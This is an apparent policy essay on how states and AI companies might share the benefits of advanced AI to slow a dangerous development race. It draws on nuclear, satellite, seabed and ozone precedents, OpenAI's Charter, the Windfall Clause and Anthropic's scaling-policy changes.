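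Amodei now wants to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries first coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without giving up the American lead. In another 2026 statement, Anthropic says the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

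A lead gives democracies time to work on safety, but probably less than Amodei wants. Their lead over China is about seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates it would be about twice that if China had no American help. Either lead would be lost if democracies delayed their progress by two years and China didn't slow down. A delay that long therefore requires China's cooperation, and a share could give China a reason to cooperate.

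Excluding China from the negotiations would make that harder. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced economies have written without them. The state newspaper China Daily made a similar point in response to Amodei's September proposal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." The newspaper accused the American companies of trying to slow China's progress, but also said planned talks on AI safety offered a chance to cooperate.

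Other critics question what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. *Current Affairs* objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and considers the American military itself a danger.

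A commenter on Tegmark's post suggests that the disagreement depends on whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. It also depends on how bad a limited authoritarian power would be. Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of winning a race. If the harm its government could do is proportional to its power, guaranteeing it 30 percent of power is no worse than a 30 percent chance of it controlling everything, and a deal also avoids the race's added risk of catastrophe. But if an authoritarian state with a permanent 30 percent share of power would be almost as bad as one that controlled the world, a deal would make that harm certain.

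The leader can limit how much a deal strengthens its rival, for example by sharing only older discoveries, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. But this also leaves the rival less able to resist if the leader breaks the deal.

### Dangerous technology in more hands

Sharing can also increase the number of people able to misuse AI. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance each year of letting it leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 2 percent with two holders and nearly 10 percent with ten. In a newsletter post about countries other than the two AI superpowers, Forethought warns that strengthening these countries could make war and reckless competition more likely, and could make it harder to prevent harm from technologies that favour attackers, such as biological weapons.

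This is a reason to choose carefully what each party receives. A state that could never have raced can receive income, or use AI through a hosted service that blocks dangerous requests, without holding a copy of the model. It would depend on the leader's goodwill, but that matters less because its share doesn't have to stop it from racing. A capable follower is unlikely to accept such terms, but the most dangerous forms of sharing should still go to as few parties as possible.

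### A future divided between two powers

A deal between only the United States and China would keep the number of holders small but could leave everyone else with nothing. Even without a deal, the two countries' dominance could give them great influence over how the rest of the world governs AI, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that great powers may also use AI exports to build spheres of influence.

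Forethought replies that two powers are still better than one. People could compare two political systems and might be able to leave one for the other. Rulers with different values could also trade, each conceding on issues that mattered less to them. These are advantages over having a single winner, but they aren't reasons to exclude other countries from a deal.

The countries with most to lose include middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have considerable scientific and economic strength but lack the resources of the two leaders. Researchers have proposed several strategies for them:

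- Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends building enough capacity to keep a choice between American and Chinese AI, without trying to match either country or cutting valuable ties.
- Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a report for the British research institute Chatham House, recommend "sovereign AI" strategies, such as specialising in one part of the supply chain.
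- Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies.

Forethought's newsletter post goes further, arguing that America's allies should demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. In its view, the allies can demand this because the United States needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. If the United States refused, the allies could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. To secure the deal, they could ask for kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

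The post also proposes that middle powers ask that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help crush them. It admits that a truly binding version would require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to AI. Checking that the AI would prevail if the Americans tried to regain control would be like predicting the winner of a civil war.

Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves, so its plan suits an arrangement that gives shares to states that never raced. But much of the middle powers' bargaining power comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. If those two countries settled their rivalry without the middle powers, the threat to switch sides would lose most of its force. Middle powers therefore have reason to demand a share before any deal is signed.

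### Terms set too early

An early deal lets both sides insure against losing, but it commits them before they understand what they are giving away. Forethought worries that people may later realise their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A poor country could similarly sell its claim on future AI income for too little.

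Forethought suggests several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it. Society could limit how much of their future resources people may commit, perhaps to 10 percent, or restrict harmful uses of what they receive. Judges or an agreed future AI model could also cancel deals that were badly conceived.

A cap could work between states too. In Forethought's earlier example, a race between the United States and China leaves the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side could promise the other only a tenth of what it ended up with, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would have about 1,000. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each side would value this as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race and 5,000 for an equal split. The cap preserves most of the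 insurance. But a party that values every unit equally would have almost as much reason to race as before, since the winner would still get 8,000 units more than the loser.

Allowing a deal to be cancelled is a riskier safeguard between states, because a leader that had pulled ahead could claim that the original terms were a mistake. Someone would have to judge whether the mistake was real or the leader simply no longer wanted to honor the deal. An AI model could make that judgment, but by then the leader might control the most capable models.

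## Earlier cases in which leaders promised to share

Leaders in other fields have promised followers a share. Three well-documented cases involve nuclear technology, and the others involve communications satellites, deep-sea minerals and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Britain and the American bomb

In September 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. The historian Andrew Brown describes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* how it then lost its lead. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Americans had begun the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

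In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain each promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over its use as well as access to technology. In return, Britain accepted that the large plants would be in the United States, and that the American president would decide what post-war commercial benefits Britain should get. The agreement promised a full exchange of scientific research. Information about designing and running large plants, which Britain would need most if it ever worked alone, depended on case-by-case arrangements.

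In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It extended "full collaboration" beyond the defeat of Japan, until both countries agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it. After his death, American officials had no authenticated text, so the secretary of war asked the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photographic copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

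President Truman made a further promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon asked for help with reactors that would produce plutonium. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that no one had told him it meant more. American officials also worried that such reactors would be vulnerable in a war, and that a new agreement would have to be made public and might upset United Nations talks on atomic energy.

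The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to American help. Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report of the correspondence, quotes his surprise that Washington would neither sign a new agreement nor act on the old ones. He also urged Canada, the third signatory, to take a strong position. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reports that the Canadian prime minister declined. The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had always given the Americans full information. Acheson took this as a way to avoid interpreting the promise.

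Congress then made cooperation largely illegal. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. Passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act made exceptions only for later treaties approved by the Senate or agreements approved by Congress. The secret wartime agreements were neither; they were one president's promises, which could not bind his successor or a Congress that didn't know about them.

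Britain still had some leverage because both countries needed uranium. Under an arrangement of July 1946 they divided new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, mainly to get more ore. According to Arneson, the resulting agreement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the available ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right of consent. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, but only as far as American law allowed. Washington could interpret this promise narrowly, and it remained more restrictive than Britain wanted. A letter to Churchill, summarised in a University of Cambridge archive catalogue, said that friendship would matter more than written agreements.

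Britain also joined the race in January 1947, when a small group of ministers secretly launched a bomb programme. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had argued that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Brown attributes the decision partly to fear of the Soviet Union, but also to distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954.

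In July 1958 the United States agreed to share with Britain again. The preamble of the new agreement, in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. A provision of American law published by govinfo requires a nation to have made such progress before the government can share weapons data with it. Britain therefore had to become a nuclear power before it could receive what it had been promised in 1944.

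Other factors besides Britain's progress helped bring about the deal. Brown emphasises the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which made the Americans feel vulnerable, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's skill in using the moment. Spy scandals had made cooperation harder in the early 1950s. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that Britain obtained the deal partly by bluffing about its hydrogen bomb, the kind of exaggeration a follower has reason to attempt.

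The agreement still exists, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials has compiled a version with amendments through July 2024. According to UK Parliament's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, Macmillan told Parliament that American law still prohibited the transfer of complete weapons. But the United States supplied detailed designs of modern hydrogen bombs. Although Britain already had its own bomb, accepting the designs made it more dependent on the United States, which gained substantial power over British nuclear policy.

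### Who disarms first

The United States offered to share atomic energy with the whole world while it was refusing Britain's request. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as his representative, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to a United Nations commission. The plan proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous atomic plant and carry out all research on atomic explosives. The authority would distribute its plants and stockpiles around the world and inspect all other atomic activity.

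The United States would make its largest concession last, after the controls were working and the parties had agreed on punishments. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its remaining knowledge. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

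The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. A document held by the National Library of New Zealand contains the complaint that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential" by making the bomb's elimination depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions.

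Whichever side moved first would have been exposed. If the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up control of its uranium, and the United States then kept its bombs, the Soviet Union would have delayed its own programme for nothing. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it couldn't have been sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building some. But the United States would still have known how to make more, so it could have recovered from a Soviet breach faster than the Soviet Union could have recovered from an American one.

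According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union couldn't develop its own. OSTI's *International Control* adds that the United States was rapidly demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union was unwilling to lose its veto. It abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, objecting that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed. Both countries continued their weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

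A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* contains Soviet documents suggesting that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Smaller concessions, made in turn, would have exposed both sides to less risk, but only if both had wanted a deal.

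### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the leaders keep their nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

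The original draft of the treaty offered much less. By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons but had promised the other states nothing in exchange. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the states that objected could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began to revise the draft in the second half of 1967. Stafford and Trager, who use the treaty as the precedent for their technology pact, argue that the leaders conceded because some followers were close enough to be a threat.

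Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars reject this account. Swango, for example, argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the Americans intended, the promise of civilian technology was essential in persuading other states to accept the treaty.

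The suppliers have partly kept the promise in Article IV. Many members have received reactors, training and advice on preventing accidents and protecting nuclear fuel. But the danger of sharing became clear in 1974, when India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Research cited by Stafford and Trager finds that this requirement persuaded some states to sign the treaty. Suppliers also restricted exports of equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and many developing countries saw these restrictions as a breach of Article IV.

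The nuclear powers have done less to comply with Article VI, which has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the end of the Cold War explains much of the decline. All five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

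A member that feels cheated can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. But a state that leaves risks sanctions and may alarm its neighbours more than the nuclear powers. Members without nuclear weapons could once also threaten to let the treaty expire, because it was due to end after 25 years unless members renewed it. In 1995 they gave up that leverage by extending the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

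The treaty explains some of the restraint since 1968, though how much is unclear. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states could grow sharply. About 40 countries could now build a bomb, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager also credit alliances, since a country under American protection has less need of its own weapons. They cite evidence that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek the bomb, while joining the treaty makes it less likely to start a weapons programme. Governments that don't want the bomb are the most willing to join, so the second result may overstate the treaty's effect.

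### Intelsat

In the satellite organisation Intelsat, which some writers propose copying for AI, the United States gave up its majority and kept to the new terms. In 1964 it was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites. It could have built a global network alone, but it invited other countries to own one jointly.

Under the interim agreements of that year, the American company Comsat held 61 percent of the ownership and votes. Western European members held 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan held the remaining 8.5 percent. New members would dilute everyone's share, but Comsat's could not fall below 50.6 percent. Comsat also managed the system, but for the most important decisions it needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote.

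Permanent agreements replaced these terms in 1973 and tied each member's ownership to its use of the satellites. If a member's share of the traffic rose from 10 to 12 percent, it had to buy another 2 percent of the organisation, and the money went to members whose share of the traffic had fallen. No member could hold more than 40 percent of the votes on the governing board. As other countries used the network more, the American share fell to about a fifth by the end of the 1990s. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

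The rule made dilution automatic, so the followers didn't have to renegotiate with a reluctant leader. The leader also continued to need the ground stations and telephone networks that foreign governments controlled. A satellite link between New York and Paris, for example, is useless without a ground station in France. Those governments could also send calls through undersea cables instead.

They were much weaker in launching satellites. When France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't operate it commercially. This strengthened the case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

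An AI leader might not need foreign partners the way a telephone network does. Tying ownership to use could also have the opposite effect: if the leader used the most AI, its share would increase.

### Mining the seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) promised a share of seabed minerals that no one had yet mined. It declares the minerals beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. An applicant for mining rights must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

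This resembles letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Because the applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, it has little reason to make one worse than the other. It also has to hand over its survey data for both parts at the start, so the followers don't have to rely on a promise to share it later.

Other terms required more of the leaders. Mining companies would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, governments would have to help finance its first mine, and the Authority would limit production. The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries also objected. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments adopted a new agreement that kept the reserved areas but removed these terms and gave groups of industrial states the power to block decisions in the Authority's council.

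Developing countries couldn't threaten to mine the seabed themselves, but they could withhold internationally recognised title to the minerals, which investors wanted before spending large sums. This leverage saved the reserved areas, but not the transfer of technology. The United States still hasn't ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

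The reserved areas haven't brought developing countries much so far. Exploration has continued for decades, but no commercial mine has opened under the Authority's rules. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored exploration in reserved areas by subsidiaries of a Canadian company, so the countries that hold the rights still rely on foreign money and technology.

### The ozone fund

In the negotiations over the ozone layer, followers had much more power to spoil the result. The Montreal Protocol (1987) required its members to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosols. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and CFCs from two countries that large could have undone much of what the members achieved.

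In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They planned to provide $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The amended treaty gives recipients unusually strong protection. Developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group. The treaty also states that developing countries' compliance will depend on their receiving the promised money and technology. If these don't arrive, a country can file a complaint, and the other members can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered that complaint. A recipient could also resume producing CFCs, which would harm the donors too.

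The treaty also restricts trade in CFCs with countries that haven't joined. In Barrett's model, coalitions stay small because countries benefit from staying outside. The trade restrictions offset that benefit, and their effect grows as more trading partners join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and the parties have since eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it originally covered.

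Anyone with the right instruments can detect large violations of the ban on CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. A secret AI project leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

The sharing was also cheap. The United States expected the health benefits of the controls to far exceed their cost, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. No country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly making refrigerants.

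### Comparing the cases

Promises lasted longest where followers could still withhold something the leader wanted. Britain is the clearest example, because the United States broke its promise to share when Britain had no bomb and shared again once Britain had one. But six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differ in many other ways. For example, Britain was a close ally in both periods, while the Soviet Union was a rival.

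None of these technologies offered an advantage as large as some people expect from advanced AI. The atomic bomb came closest, but the American monopoly lasted only four years and didn't let the United States impose its will on the Soviet Union. The most successful arrangements, Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol, were those in which the leader had the least to gain by cheating. The nuclear cases are therefore better guides to AI, though less encouraging.

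The scores below are rough judgments. Reversibility means how easily the leader could take back what it had shared or stop sharing.

| Case | Leverage the followers kept | Verifiability | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–British cooperation, 1943–46 | Low, apart from uranium | Low; Britain couldn't see what the Americans withheld | High | The United States cut off most cooperation |
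| US–British cooperation from 1958 | Medium; Britain had its own bomb | Medium | Medium; designs can't be taken back, but new information can stop | Still in force |
| Baruch Plan | Low for the Soviet Union under the American order of steps | High on paper, but never tested | High until the final stage | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, civilian technology | Medium; members can leave | High at declared sites, lower elsewhere | Medium | Partly kept |
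| Non-Proliferation Treaty, disarmament | Low after 1995 | Medium | High | Large cuts, but no disarmament |
| Intelsat | High; followers controlled the other end of each link | High; members could measure traffic | Low | Kept, and the American share fell |
| Seabed regime | Low; followers could withhold only legal title | High for reserved areas | High before mining began | Leaders removed the most demanding terms |
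| Montreal Protocol | High; followers could resume production | High for large violations | Medium; donors could stop paying | Kept, with nearly all the original chemicals eliminated |

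## Sharing arrangements between AI companies

Unlike rival states, companies can rely on courts to enforce their agreements, but AI companies have seldom made such agreements to share anything with rivals. Most of their promises are about what they would do with enormous profits or how carefully they would develop AI.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

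OpenAI would have to keep this promise only after falling behind, and the Charter offers it nothing in return for its help. The Charter also doesn't promise rival labs a share if OpenAI comes first. But a leader that trusted the promise could be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a single rival can be completely safe once that rival drops out, however small its lead.

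OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned, how likely they are to succeed and whether they are ahead. If OpenAI and a rival each had a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the rival's chance would be high enough for OpenAI to stop competing, but OpenAI could continue as long as it expected to be first. It may well expect to be, since Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites a recent prediction by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

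The promise formally survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on several conditions, including that the corporation adopt and publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain reports that the clause was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but that there was little sign of how the company now regards it.

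OpenAI's newer statements leave out the Charter's promise to stop competing. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares the Charter with five principles that Altman published in April and concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter. But in June OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work, and in one of them it reserves the right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*. In the April document, OpenAI also expects to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to stop competing.

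A rival lab isn't a party to the agreements with the attorneys general, so it probably couldn't sue OpenAI for refusing to help. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but they would find it harder to enforce a clause when OpenAI decides whether its conditions have been met.

However, the restructuring agreements may have made the promise easier to keep. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If assisting a rival counts as such a matter, the directors couldn't refuse on the grounds that investors would lose money. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a safety or security matter. The critics want its first annual report on its mission, due soon, to confirm whether the promise still holds and explain how the company would carry it out.

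### A share of windfall profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign contracts to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rate rises in brackets, as in an income tax. The brackets depend on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The authors give these rates as an illustration:

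| Profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. In total it donates $209 billion, about 10 percent of its profit. A company that made $150 billion, more than almost any company has ever made in a year, would owe only $500 million.

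O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them and a lot if it succeeds. The company gains goodwill in the meantime. They prefer a contract to a policy statement because later managers couldn't simply abandon a contract. They also argue that American directors could sign one without breaching their duties to shareholders, since courts allow reasonable corporate donations.

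Like other pledges to good causes, the clause provides aid rather than sharing power. It could still slow a race, but its illustrative rates are probably too low to do so. In the earlier example from Bova and colleagues' model, firms had to pledge about 53 percent of the prize to make the race completely safe. Under the clause's illustrative brackets, a company's total payment is always less than 50 percent of its profit.

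Since companies that don't sign would also benefit from a safer race, Bova and colleagues suggest a version of the clause that takes effect only if every competitor has signed. No signatory would then be at a disadvantage, but a single holdout, such as a Chinese developer, could keep it from taking effect.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company earning such profits might also become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It could also pay less without breaking the contract by spending more on research and rented computing power, which a developer in a race has strong reason to do. If the company in the example spent another $1.5 trillion this way, its profit would fall to $500 billion and its donation to $4 billion.

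No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. Under the 2019 terms, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive whatever exceeded the caps. The restructuring removed the caps and instead gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, shares amounting to about a quarter of the company. Not For Private Gain values this stake at close to $200 billion. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

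The Foundation now has something valuable even if OpenAI never earns extraordinary profits. But if OpenAI did earn them, which is the case O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause for, the Foundation would get about a quarter of each further dollar. Under the cap, it would eventually have received all of it. Neither arrangement gives rival labs a share.

### Owning part of a rival

Labs could also own part of one another. Suppose that three equal labs compete as in Gan's model, and the owners of each lab swap shares until they hold a fraction s of each rival. They then lose less when a rival gains on them. If managers act for their lab's original owners, the racing hurdle becomes:

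Nr(1 − 2s) + κ(N − 1)π(1 − 3s)

Gan doesn't model share swaps, but his formula extends to them directly:

| Stake in each rival | Stake kept in own lab | Racing hurdle, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.25 |

The arrangement in the last row has the same effect as pooling the labs' entire value, so the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

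Existing links between AI companies are much less even. Court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. If Google takes a dollar of value from Anthropic, it loses about 14 cents as a shareholder. Anthropic has no similar reason to avoid taking value from Google. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it would suffer if one of them caused a catastrophe. But it also sells chips to all of them, and a faster race increases its sales.

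Economists disagree about how much shared ownership weakens competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that large investors' overlapping stakes in American airlines had raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and found no effect on prices. These investors held small stakes in many companies, and airline managers may have had little reason to consider the investors' other holdings. The effect could be stronger if a few AI labs held large stakes directly in one another.

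In a 2019 theoretical model, Ángel López and Xavier Vives found that overlapping ownership tends to reduce research spending when the research mainly takes business from rivals, but can increase it when rivals also benefit from the results. Overlapping ownership might therefore encourage labs to do more safety research that others can use. It might also encourage capability research if the findings leaked easily.

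A merger removes the contest between the merging labs. In Gan's model, three racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two labs, these figures fall to 11 percent and 53 percent. With four or five labs, the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. These cases change the number of labs without combining their staff and computers, so they don't show exactly what a merger would do.

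According to press reports, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, after dismissing Altman, but Amodei declined. OpenAI's restructuring agreements now require the Foundation's written approval before the corporation merges material assets. The attorneys general must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control.

OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake, according to Not For Private Gain. This proposal would share ownership with the government and give followers nothing.

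### A pause pledge under competition

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. But the policy allowed looser rules in an emergency, such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

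Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage governments and other companies to adopt similar requirements, but the US government was now prioritizing competitiveness.

Gan's model supports part of this argument. If one of three labs cuts capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power, the others cut theirs only to 46 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, but it would fall to 52 percent if all three labs made the same cut. By the same formulas, the restrained lab would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33 to about 19 percent.

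A lab that holds back alone therefore loses a lot and makes development only slightly safer. Anthropic feared instead that a pause could leave the world worse off. That fear depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, whereas the labs in Gan's model are all equally careful.

Under the revised policy, Anthropic can still pause when it is well ahead and has the least to lose by pausing, but it is no longer committed to pausing in a close race, when haste is most dangerous. Anthropic has made safety central to its reputation, so a rival that cares less about safety would probably have given up such a commitment sooner, though one company's decision doesn't prove that every voluntary promise will fail.

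OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still includes a similar promise to stop developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating the second document, but that document omits the stopping rule, so the company's strongest promise has weaker legal backing.

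OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026, when its model Astra approached the critical level in cyber operations. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Companies may accept a short pause to fix their own systems, especially after an embarrassing accident, but a company gives up much less by pausing briefly than by letting a competitor pull ahead.

### Pacing together

If one lab would lose too much by slowing down alone, the labs could try to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes first embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordination between companies and governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk, who heads xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to the Indian outlet ETV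 Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

Embedded evaluators could shorten how long a lab can hide new capabilities, but they don't limit how fast the lab develops them. Even a modest binding limit on speed could achieve a lot. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. A voluntary promise to follow such a rule wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it.

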